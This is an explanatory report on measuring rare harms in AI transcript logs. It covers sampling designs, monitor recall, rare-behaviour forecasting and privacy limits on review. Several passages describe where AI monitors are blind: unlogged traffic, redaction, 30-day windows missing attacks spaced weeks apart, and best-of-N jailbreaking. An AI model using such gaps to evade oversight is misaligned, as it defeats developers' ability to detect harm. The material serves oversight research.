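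Pinterest uses a version of targeted sampling with no fixed threshold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest selects each item with a probability proportional to its views times (s^γ + ε), where s is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. An AI model labels the sampled items, and analysts weight the results to account for the selection probabilities.

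Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, samples drawn using both views and risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn using views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With such strong targeting, the few low-scoring items in the sample have very large weights, so 10,000 labels provide about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

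When the risk scores in the simulation deteriorated, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. A poor monitor therefore wastes labels but doesn't distort the estimate, as long as the labels are right. However, violations made up about 0.5% of the items in the simulation, which is 50 times the harm rate in the example of a million transcripts.

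### Groups by risk, user and novelty

Stratified sampling means dividing the log into groups and sampling each at its own rate. The groups don't have to be based on a monitor's score. In another invented example, the developer divides a log of a million transcripts into three groups and reads 1,000 from each.

| Group | Transcripts | Harms found | Each one stands for | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
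| Agents that can delete files or move money | 20,000 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Other transcripts from new users | 80,000 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The reviewers found 12 harms in 3,000 transcripts, or 0.4%. The weighted estimate is 360 in a million, or 0.036%, about a tenth of that rate. If the developer moves 500 readings from the last group to the first next month, it will find about 17 harms instead of 12. The weighted estimate will still be 360, because each harm found in the first group will represent 13 transcripts instead of 20.

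Sampling by user also requires weights. If reviewers pick one conversation at random from each user, a user's only conversation is certain to be in the sample, while each conversation from a user with 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The analyst has to multiply each result by that user's number of conversations, or the estimate will describe the average user instead of the average conversation.

Grouping transcripts by novelty is useful because a monitor built around known harms is more likely to miss unfamiliar ones. A developer could measure how closely each transcript resembles those that people have already read, and read more of the transcripts that are unlike any of them. New material can also drop out of a sample. At Pinterest, fresh content may not have a risk score yet, so Dobi and colleagues assign it a typical one, such as the day's median, to keep it eligible for sampling.

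Some transcripts reach reviewers because a user complained or an employee sent a tip. Nobody knows how likely these were to be selected, so they have no valid sampling weight. The developer can add them to the number of harms found but can't use them to estimate how many other harms there are.

### Correcting the monitor with human labels

Another approach is to use the monitor's verdict on every transcript as a first estimate, then use human labels to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. For a harm rate, the formula is

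estimated rate = the monitor's flag rate on all transcripts − (its flag rate − the human harm rate) on the sample people read.

The term in brackets estimates the monitor's bias. It requires a random sample from the same traffic, so, unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, it does not rely on error rates measured elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

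In the example of a million transcripts, the monitor flags 1%. Suppose people read 10,000 random transcripts. On average, these include 99.2 false alarms and 0.2 missed harms, so the estimated bias is 0.99 percentage points, and subtracting it from 1% gives the true rate of 0.01%. But the number of false alarms typically varies by about ten either way, which changes the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true rate. Using only the human labels would give a standard error about a tenth as large.

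*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels a weight between zero and one, depending on how well they match the human ones. According to its abstract, the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data." According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), machine labels given the best possible weight reduce the number of human labels needed by roughly R², the share of the variation in the human labels that they explain. For a rare harm, R² is close to precision times recall. Here that is 0.8% × 80%, or 0.64%, so the developer would need to read about 64 fewer transcripts in every 10,000. If half of the monitor's flags were correct, with the same recall, the reduction would be 40%.

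Even this small saving isn't guaranteed. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the promise in *PPI++* holds only as the number of human labels becomes large. With fewer labels, errors in estimating the weight can add more uncertainty than the machine labels remove. For data that follow a bell curve, machine labels help only if their correlation with human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 102 human labels, that threshold is 0.1. The paper also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by splitting the labels in two.

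Rare harm produces a more extreme failure. If human reviewers find no harms in the random sample, their labels don't vary, so the estimated weight and the estimated harm rate are both zero, no matter what the monitor flagged.

The monitor is much more useful for choosing which transcripts people read than for correcting the estimate from a random sample afterwards. In the example, using its flags to choose the sample can cut the reading needed for a given precision by about 70%, compared with 0.64% for the correction. This kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, is better suited to common behaviours such as flattery or unhelpful refusals, where a monitor's labels can explain much of the variation.

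### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about unflagged documents for more than a decade. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and large companies use software to find them among millions of files. The documents that the software or its users set aside as irrelevant form the "null set". An elusion test draws a random sample from this set to estimate elusion, the share of the set that is relevant.

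The test became a point of dispute because the party harmed by a bad search can't see what it is missing. In the 2018 case *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants proposed instead that the parties meet if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain kinds of document were missing.

A common sample size was 2,399 documents, enough to measure elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this number in the field. If all 2,399 are irrelevant, the true elusion rate could still be 1 in 800. In an unflagged pile of 990,000 transcripts, that would allow about 1,240 harms, and the monitor's recall could be as low as 6%. Recall can be low even when elusion is close to zero, because a tiny share of a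 very large pile can be many more harms than the monitor found.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, analysed the errors that small samples cause. In one example, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so its recall is 25%. Samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents produce an average estimate of 31%. About one in 20 of the unretrieved samples contain no relevant documents, which makes recall appear perfect. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to take smaller samples, and recommends that they report an interval that reflects the uncertainty about both groups of documents.

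Some courts have required a fuller test. A 2018 order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* required parties that used the software to sample 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that human readers had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. A lawyer familiar with the case then had to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate of recall for the whole review. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not proof of one.

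This protocol would not work for the harms in the example. A sample of 2,000 from the unflagged pile has a 96% chance of containing none of the 20 harms, which would make the estimated recall 100%. If it contained one, that harm would be extrapolated to 495 and the estimate would fall to 14%. No sample of this size could produce the true figure of 80%. Lawyers can use samples of this size because the documents they want are usually much more common. In Webber's example, 2,000 unretrieved documents would contain about 60 relevant ones.

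Another question under the Illinois order was whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the parties already had. The question is sensible for AI developers too, because the 500th example of a known failure matters less than the first example of a new one. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that a search with high recall will rarely miss a whole topic. If a party has found 2.2 million relevant documents and none covers a certain topic, then with 95% confidence that topic makes up less than about 1 in 700,000 of the relevant documents.

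This argument assumes that documents on the missing topic were as likely to be found as any others. That assumption often fails for a monitor, which may miss every example of a harm that its instructions don't describe. The numbers in the example are also much smaller, and its 80 harms could support a bound of only about 4% of all harms, even if the monitor were equally good at finding every kind.

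Courts have not settled on a standard for validating AI document review. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites one court that ordered a party to disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum, and another that required "reasonable steps" to validate the review without specifying any.

### How recall multiplies along a pipeline

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test on its own can overestimate recall. The test checks the documents that nobody read but not those that people read and wrongly rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly criticizes vendors who want to validate only the software and exempt the keyword searches before it and the human reading after it. It argues that recall should measure what the whole effort retrieves from the entire collection.

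The overall recall of transcript review is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose a developer logs half of its AI activity. Of the harms in the log, 90% are in transcripts complete enough for the monitor to read. The monitor flags 80% of those, and people recognise 90% of the flagged ones. Overall recall is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%, although each stage after logging works fairly well. If people have time to read only a tenth of the flags, overall recall falls to about 3%.

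Raising the monitor's recall from 80% to 95% would increase the total to 38%. Logging 60% of activity instead of 50% would increase it to 39% and may be much easier.

The product is accurate only if each figure describes the harms that got through the earlier stages. If the monitor mostly flags blatant cases, people may recognise more of them than they would of a random sample of harms, and true overall recall will be higher than the product. The coverage figure is more likely to be too high, because users with something to hide may prefer a mode that keeps no record. If harm is twice as common in the unlogged half as in the logged half, the log contains a third of all harms, and overall recall is about 22%.

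### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

All these methods need some harms to count. Other methods try to estimate harms too rare to appear in a sample by sending the same prompts to the model again. They rely on the fact that a prompt that usually draws a harmless reply may occasionally draw a harmful one, as Angell and colleagues found when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request. The probability of a harmful reply can be measured this way even if that reply has never occurred in real use.

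In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful behaviour. For each prompt in the small set, they estimate the chance that a single reply will show that behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will lie close to a straight line on this plot. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to estimate the highest score in the larger set.

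For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing harm (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line is straight, the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about −2.7 at 10,000 and −1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce harm about 1.7% of the time.

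The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most tests, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes far less computation than generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

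Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within the tenfold range. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller test that generated real replies and searched them for a keyword, the first method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would produce harm in more than half of its replies.

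A developer could apply this to its log by replaying a sample of prompts and tracking the highest probabilities over time. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar use, with the highest probability so far serving as a warning of how close the model is to misbehaving. This would help with the unflagged transcripts, because 1,000 clean transcripts look the same whether the model never came close to causing harm or came close several times.

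The forecast can fail if future prompts come from a different distribution than the tested ones. The researchers did not study this, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The trend can also change beyond the tested range. Ten points from ordinary conversations might follow a smooth trend, but a forecast based on them can't account for a new trick that makes the model comply every time. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas a developer that replays 1,000 prompts to forecast a day of 10 million conversations must extrapolate by a factor of 10,000.

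### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by sampling directly takes tens of thousands of replies to each prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. The method resembles the weighting of flagged transcripts but applies to a model's possible replies instead of a log. They generate replies from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, in which harm is common, and then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy.

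Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy does so half the time. The expected number of harmful replies in a sample of 500 is 0.05 from the original and 250 from the copy. Those 250 have an average weight of 1/5,000, so their total weight is 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's probability of one in 10,000.

The researchers make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and adding the difference to that activity as the model writes. They can blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words, so that the two don't diverge too far. They run an automatic search on a tenth of the prompts to find the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

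The researchers used the same 313 requests and five models as in their repeated sampling, and generally got the same answer from 1,000 of the unsafe copy's replies as from 10,000 of the original's. Across all their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute force. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, although they tested each with only 20 prompts.

Their results also show that one logged prompt reveals little about similar ones. They had another AI model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewrite. A reviewer who replayed only the original would consider the topic safe.

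The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. This was easier than predicting real traffic because they split the rewrites at random, so both groups contained versions of nearly every request.

Importance sampling relies on the unsafe copy producing the same kinds of harm as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the copy almost never reproduces, most estimates will miss it and a few will be far too high, just as with a harm in the unflagged pile that counts as 990. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't have. If the AI judge mislabels replies, the estimate will include those errors. The experiments covered only single replies from small models that don't reason before answering.

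### Bounds instead of estimates

Forecasts and importance sampling give a best guess. Other researchers have looked for guaranteed limits, but each guarantee covers less than a developer would want.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that a model will give a harmful reply to one prompt. They treat the model's possible replies as a tree that branches at every word, with a known probability for each branch. Their algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a classifier flags a partial reply as harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. The true probability can't be lower than this total, because the branches don't overlap and unexplored ones could only add to it.

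One test asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models write in, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave a 95% interval from zero to 4.9% for their probability. With the same budget, the tree search found examples of harmful replies and proved that their probability was at least 6 in 10 million. That minimum and sampling's upper limit of 4.9% differ by a factor of about 80,000. The tree search gives no upper limit of its own, so it can never show that a model is safe.

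The proof also assumes that the classifier is right and that a reply can't become harmless once part of it is harmful. In this test, the classifier only checked for the names of certain chemicals, so a reply that named one to warn against it would have counted as harmful.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many replies a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. They use methods from medical survival studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. Similarly, if a prompt has produced 50 safe replies when the sampling budget runs out, researchers know only that it takes more than 50 replies to get an unsafe one.

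The researchers train a model to predict waiting times from the text of the prompt. They then check its predictions on other prompts, sampling a limited number of replies to each. Since they set these limits, they know how likely each prompt was to get enough replies to test its prediction. They weight each result by the inverse of that probability, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does, and lower the predictions until no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, appear too optimistic. Experiments with a Llama model and a public set of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies supported the theory.

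The guarantee holds even if later replies depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps adjusting a request. But it applies to prompts on average, so a 90% bound allows one new prompt in ten to produce an unsafe reply sooner than predicted, and these exceptions may be the most dangerous prompts. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same source as the ones used for checking.

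### Prompts that nobody logged

All four methods start with a set of prompts and run a model on them. They can't show what happens with prompts that were never logged, such as those in the half of activity that the developer in the pipeline example didn't record. Replaying is also harder for agents than for chatbots, because many of an agent's inputs are tool results that depend on what it did earlier. The developer would have to rebuild the files and websites the agent was using. For long conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's replies, but the estimate then depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

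Replaying prompts can't make up for having too few of them. If a developer took the 1,000 clean transcripts from the unflagged pile and ran each prompt 1,000 times, it would get a million replies, but from only 1,000 prompts. If one prompt in 5,000 reliably leads to harm, there is an 82% chance that the 1,000 include no such prompt, in which case no number of replays would reveal the problem.

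## How do privacy rules limit what can be reviewed?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, suicidal thoughts, arrests and unreleased products. Serious harm is more likely in these conversations than in most, because a bad answer about an overdose matters more than one about a recipe. People also least want strangers to read these conversations. Privacy rules therefore tend to remove the conversations where reviewers would find the most harm, and the developer usually can't measure how much harm they contained.

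### Project Lily

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. They do this to improve the model rather than to search for harm, but they read the same kind of material a safety reviewer would.

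The contractors can see whole conversations but not usernames. They may also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), this summary sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first with a model called Privacy Filter, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

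Judging by its published results, the filter will probably miss some personal details. OpenAI reports that the public version found 98% of those in a standard test. If a long conversation contains 20 such details and misses are independent, there is about a one in three chance that the filter misses at least one. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, which may do better, but real conversations may be harder than the test.

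The conversations would not be anonymous even if OpenAI's filter scored perfectly, because it looks for only eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. A user who says they are the only heart surgeon on a small island and asks about a malpractice claim has given none of these, but would be easy to identify. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

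Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. Its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* had already explained that authorised staff and contractors could read content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve the models. Users could opt out of review for model improvement. The information was public, but someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

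Constantin reports that Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who switch on a setting, after removing account identifiers, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

### Laws that limit review and laws that require records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows companies to collect personal data only for specific purposes, and to keep only what those purposes require, for only as long as necessary. Safety can be a legitimate purpose, but a developer that collected a conversation to answer a question still has to justify having people read it. The duty to minimise data also conflicts with the need for large samples. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate above one in a million takes about 3 million transcripts with no harm in them, and the developer would have to explain why a smaller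 number wouldn't be enough. Health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.

A company that hides usernames from its reviewers must still tell users about those reviewers. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this duty in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU banking authority had replaced names with codes in comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, then passed the comments to a consultancy. The Court held that such "pseudonymised" data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when the original holder collects the data, and depends on whether that holder can identify them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but Constantin argues that by the same reasoning OpenAI's obligation began when it collected the conversation, whether or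 not its contractors could identify the user.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The original start date for most of these systems was 2 August 2026, but Data Privacy and Security Insider describes a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay several of the Act's deadlines, so the duty may begin later. It will do little for most transcript review, because general-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems and a log of events need not contain the conversation itself.

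In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, has bound most hospitals and insurers since 2003. It covers a hospital's assistant that handles patient records, but not what someone tells an ordinary chatbot about their symptoms. One approved method of anonymizing patient records removes 18 kinds of identifier, including any date about the patient more exact than a year. A reviewer then can't tell whether the assistant booked an urgent appointment for the next day or the next month.

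Courts can also force a developer to keep or hand over transcripts. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The newspaper then demanded 20 million conversations, which OpenAI publicly opposed in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to produce them with identifying details removed. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers whose conversations it never stored, which gives businesses with secrets a strong reason to prefer that no log exists.

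### Zero retention and the 30-day rule

Many businesses have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the AI company discards each prompt and reply after processing it. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody can review it later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse. The company keeps these for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

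In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. The variations are easy to recognise together, even though each may look innocent. Attackers can also split spying and extortion campaigns into many separate tasks.

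By default, no Anthropic employee can read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes most data after 30 days, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the company's general policy could allow it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

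These protections did not satisfy many customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

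Anthropic's customers explained that letting another company hold their data meant new contracts and notices to their own clients. Many also operate under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. In September 2026, Anthropic responded with a new system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for serious misuse, and the flags go to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

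The 30-day requirement remains the default, despite Willing's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, offers zero retention only to eligible customers, for their internal applications and for a limited time while the new system is introduced.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026 and planned to start introducing it in September. It also looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

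Both designs could catch harms that a check on single requests would miss, but they also make it hard for the developer to measure how well its monitor works. If ten of 1,000 alerts were real, OpenAI would see 1,000 labels and could not identify the ten unless customers chose to share what they knew. Under Anthropic's system, a company that wants the alerts checked must provide the staff, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The unflagged transcripts are in the customer's account too, so only the customer can sample them for missed harms.

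### What a clean sample can't show about excluded traffic

If a share x of traffic leaves no reviewable record, then

overall harm rate = (1 − x) × rate in the logged part + x × rate in the unlogged part.

A clean sample of logged transcripts bounds only the logged traffic's contribution to the overall rate. Without further information, the rate in the unlogged traffic could be anything up to 100%, so if 20% of traffic is unlogged, the overall rate could still be as high as 20%. Reading every logged transcript would not lower this bound.

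It is unrealistic to assume that every private conversation is harmful, so the developer has to assume how much more common harm could be in unlogged conversations than in logged ones. In the earlier example, a company with 10 million conversations a day read 365,000 transcripts in a year and found no harm. The table shows the upper bound on its daily harms if it could review only 80% of its traffic.

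| Assumed harm rate in the unlogged fifth | Upper bound on harms a day |
|---|---|
| Same as in the logged part | 82 |
| Up to 10 times as high | 230 |
| Up to 100 times as high | 1,700 |
| No assumption | 2 million |

The choice of assumption matters far more than the number of transcripts read. A tenfold difference is plausible if people with something to hide prefer the unlogged mode.

Even a small sample of the excluded traffic would greatly reduce this uncertainty. If the company could get permission to read 3,000 random conversations from the unlogged fifth and all were clean, that part's harm rate could be at most about 0.1%, and the most it could add to the overall rate would fall from 20% to 0.02%. That would still allow up to 2,000 harms a day, so the sample would show only that harms aren't common in the excluded traffic, not that there are none.

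Opt-outs cause a subtler bias, because the remaining sample looks complete. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million involve a user in crisis, and people who allow review account for 30% of all conversations but only 10% of the crisis ones. Reviewers would have access to 300,000 conversations, including 100 with a user in crisis, and would estimate a rate of one in 3,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000. Reading more of these conversations would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Users who delete their most embarrassing chats create the same bias.

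People may opt out because of what their conversations contain, and weighting can't correct for that. It can only correct for differences that the developer can see, such as country or type of account.

### Missing words and missing months

Redaction leaves a transcript in the sample but can hide the evidence of harm. In OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter, the filter replaces the sender's and recipient's names in a short work email with the same private-person label and masks a project file number. If an agent sent that email to the wrong person, or opened the wrong file, the redacted version would look the same as a correct one. Redacting names and dates can also hide that the target of an insulting message is the user's former partner, or that the user is 14.

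Redaction therefore lowers recall. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, reviewers would need 50% more clean transcripts to support the same bound. For a harm that depends entirely on who someone is, recall may fall to nearly zero. The filter also removes harmless words by mistake. In OpenAI's test, about 3% of what it masked was not personal information.

Deleting transcripts quickly limits what reviewers can find when they learn about a new kind of harm. Anthropic began reviewing old evaluation transcripts in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found an incident from April, according to a letter sent to the company by US Representative Casar's office. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, so the rules for customer data did not apply. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, the April record would have been gone by the end of May.

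Suppose a harm occurs at random, once every 60 days on average, and nobody thinks to look for it until the end of the year. A log of the past 30 days has a 39% chance of containing an example, compared with 99.8% for a log of the whole year.

A 30-day window can also miss patterns. If an attacker makes three requests 20 days apart, no 30-day window contains more than two. A monitor that needs all three to recognise the attack would fail unless it had saved something from the first, such as a flag or a short summary. But a longer log exposes more people if someone steals it or a court demands it.

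### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers can also learn about conversations without having people read them. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It works in several steps:

1. An AI model reads each conversation, records features such as its language, and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
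3. An AI model reads a selection of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the whole group.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and arranges them into broader topics for analysts to browse.

In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation in the network looked like a violation, but the accounts used similar prompts, so they stood out as a group.

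By contrast, an isolated harm may be obvious to anyone who reads the transcript, but there are too few similar conversations to form a group. Suppose a group must include at least 25 users to be reported, and the company with 10 million conversations a day runs a system like Clio on all of them. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would produce about ten cases a day, too few to appear in a daily report. It could appear in a weekly report, with about 70 cases, if they came from different users and the algorithm grouped them together. If the algorithm split them evenly among four topics, each group would have about 18 cases and the system would discard all four. A harm that happened only once would not appear in a report covering any length of time.

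Small groups may also go unnoticed inside larger ones. If ten requests for help with a dangerous chemical end up among 5,000 conversations about chemistry homework, a model that reads 50 random summaries from the group has a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten, and the group's title will probably be about homework. Lowering the minimum group size would help analysts see rare topics, but a description of three people's conversations could reveal who they are.

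Clio also can't analyse data the developer isn't allowed to process. Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements, so the bound on excluded traffic also applies to Clio's results.

### Differential privacy and small counts

A minimum group size is a rule of thumb and does not guarantee privacy. If a company publishes that 25 users discussed a topic and later that 26 did, someone who knows who the new user is can infer that this person discussed it. *Differential privacy* provides a mathematical guarantee against this. It requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, the maximum factor is about 1.65.

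The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. If each person can change the count by at most one, the scale of the noise must be 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

This noise hardly matters for a count of 3,000, but it is nearly as large as a count of three harmful transcripts. If the true count is three, the published figure has an 11% chance of being zero or less. If the true count is zero, it has the same chance of being three or more. A 95% interval extends about six above and below the published figure.

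Strong differential privacy hides whether any one person is in the data, so it must also hide whether one person did something catastrophic. More sophisticated analysis can't remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a developer wants an alarm based on differentially private results, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no harm. If one user causes harm, the chance of an alarm can rise by a factor of at most 1.65, to 8.2%. With three such users, the factor is at most 1.65³, which gives a chance of at most about 22%.

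Heavy users and repeated reports both increase the noise needed. If one person can add up to ten transcripts to the count, the noise must be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of 28. If the company publishes a new count every day for 30 days at ε = 0.5, the simplest method of adding up privacy loss gives a total ε of 15 for someone who appears every day, which is almost no protection. To keep the monthly total at 0.5, the company would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 85 to each daily count, or publish only one count a month.

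In 2025, Google researchers built Urania, a differentially private system modelled on Clio. It adds noise when grouping conversations and describes each group using keywords that enough conversations share. This provides a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's minimum group sizes and AI checks, but topics that only a few people discuss will usually disappear from the results. Urania can track common problems, such as whether more users are asking for medical advice. To find a single dangerous transcript, a developer still needs a monitor that can flag individual conversations and someone with permission to read them.

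### Machine readers, secure rooms and volunteers

Screening transcripts with a monitor first reduces how many conversations people read, and a more precise monitor reduces the number further. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, people would read 9,920 harmless conversations to find 80 harmful ones, but only 80 harmless ones if half of the flags were correct.

However, in the same example, reviewers had to read about 40,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harm in any of them to show that the monitor caught at least half of all harms. Nearly all of those transcripts belong to people who have done nothing to attract attention, so reading them is the hardest to justify. A second AI model could read them instead, but it may miss the same harms as the monitor.

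Technical controls can make machine reading easier to trust. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer, and remote attestation lets outsiders verify what software is running there. This combination could provide stronger guarantees than a company's promise not to look. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Both matter for review, because a user who disputes a flag may need a person to read the conversation, and a developer has to validate a monitor again whenever it changes.

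A secure review room is more useful when people need the full context. Reviewers read unredacted transcripts on computers from which they can't copy anything, and the company records what they open. This avoids the loss of recall from redaction and lets the developer measure that loss. It could give one group of reviewers 200 known harmful transcripts in full and another group the same 200 after redaction. If the first group caught 180 and the second 120, the developer would know how much to adjust its results from redacted transcripts. But a secure room won't satisfy a bank whose rules forbid outsiders from seeing the material.

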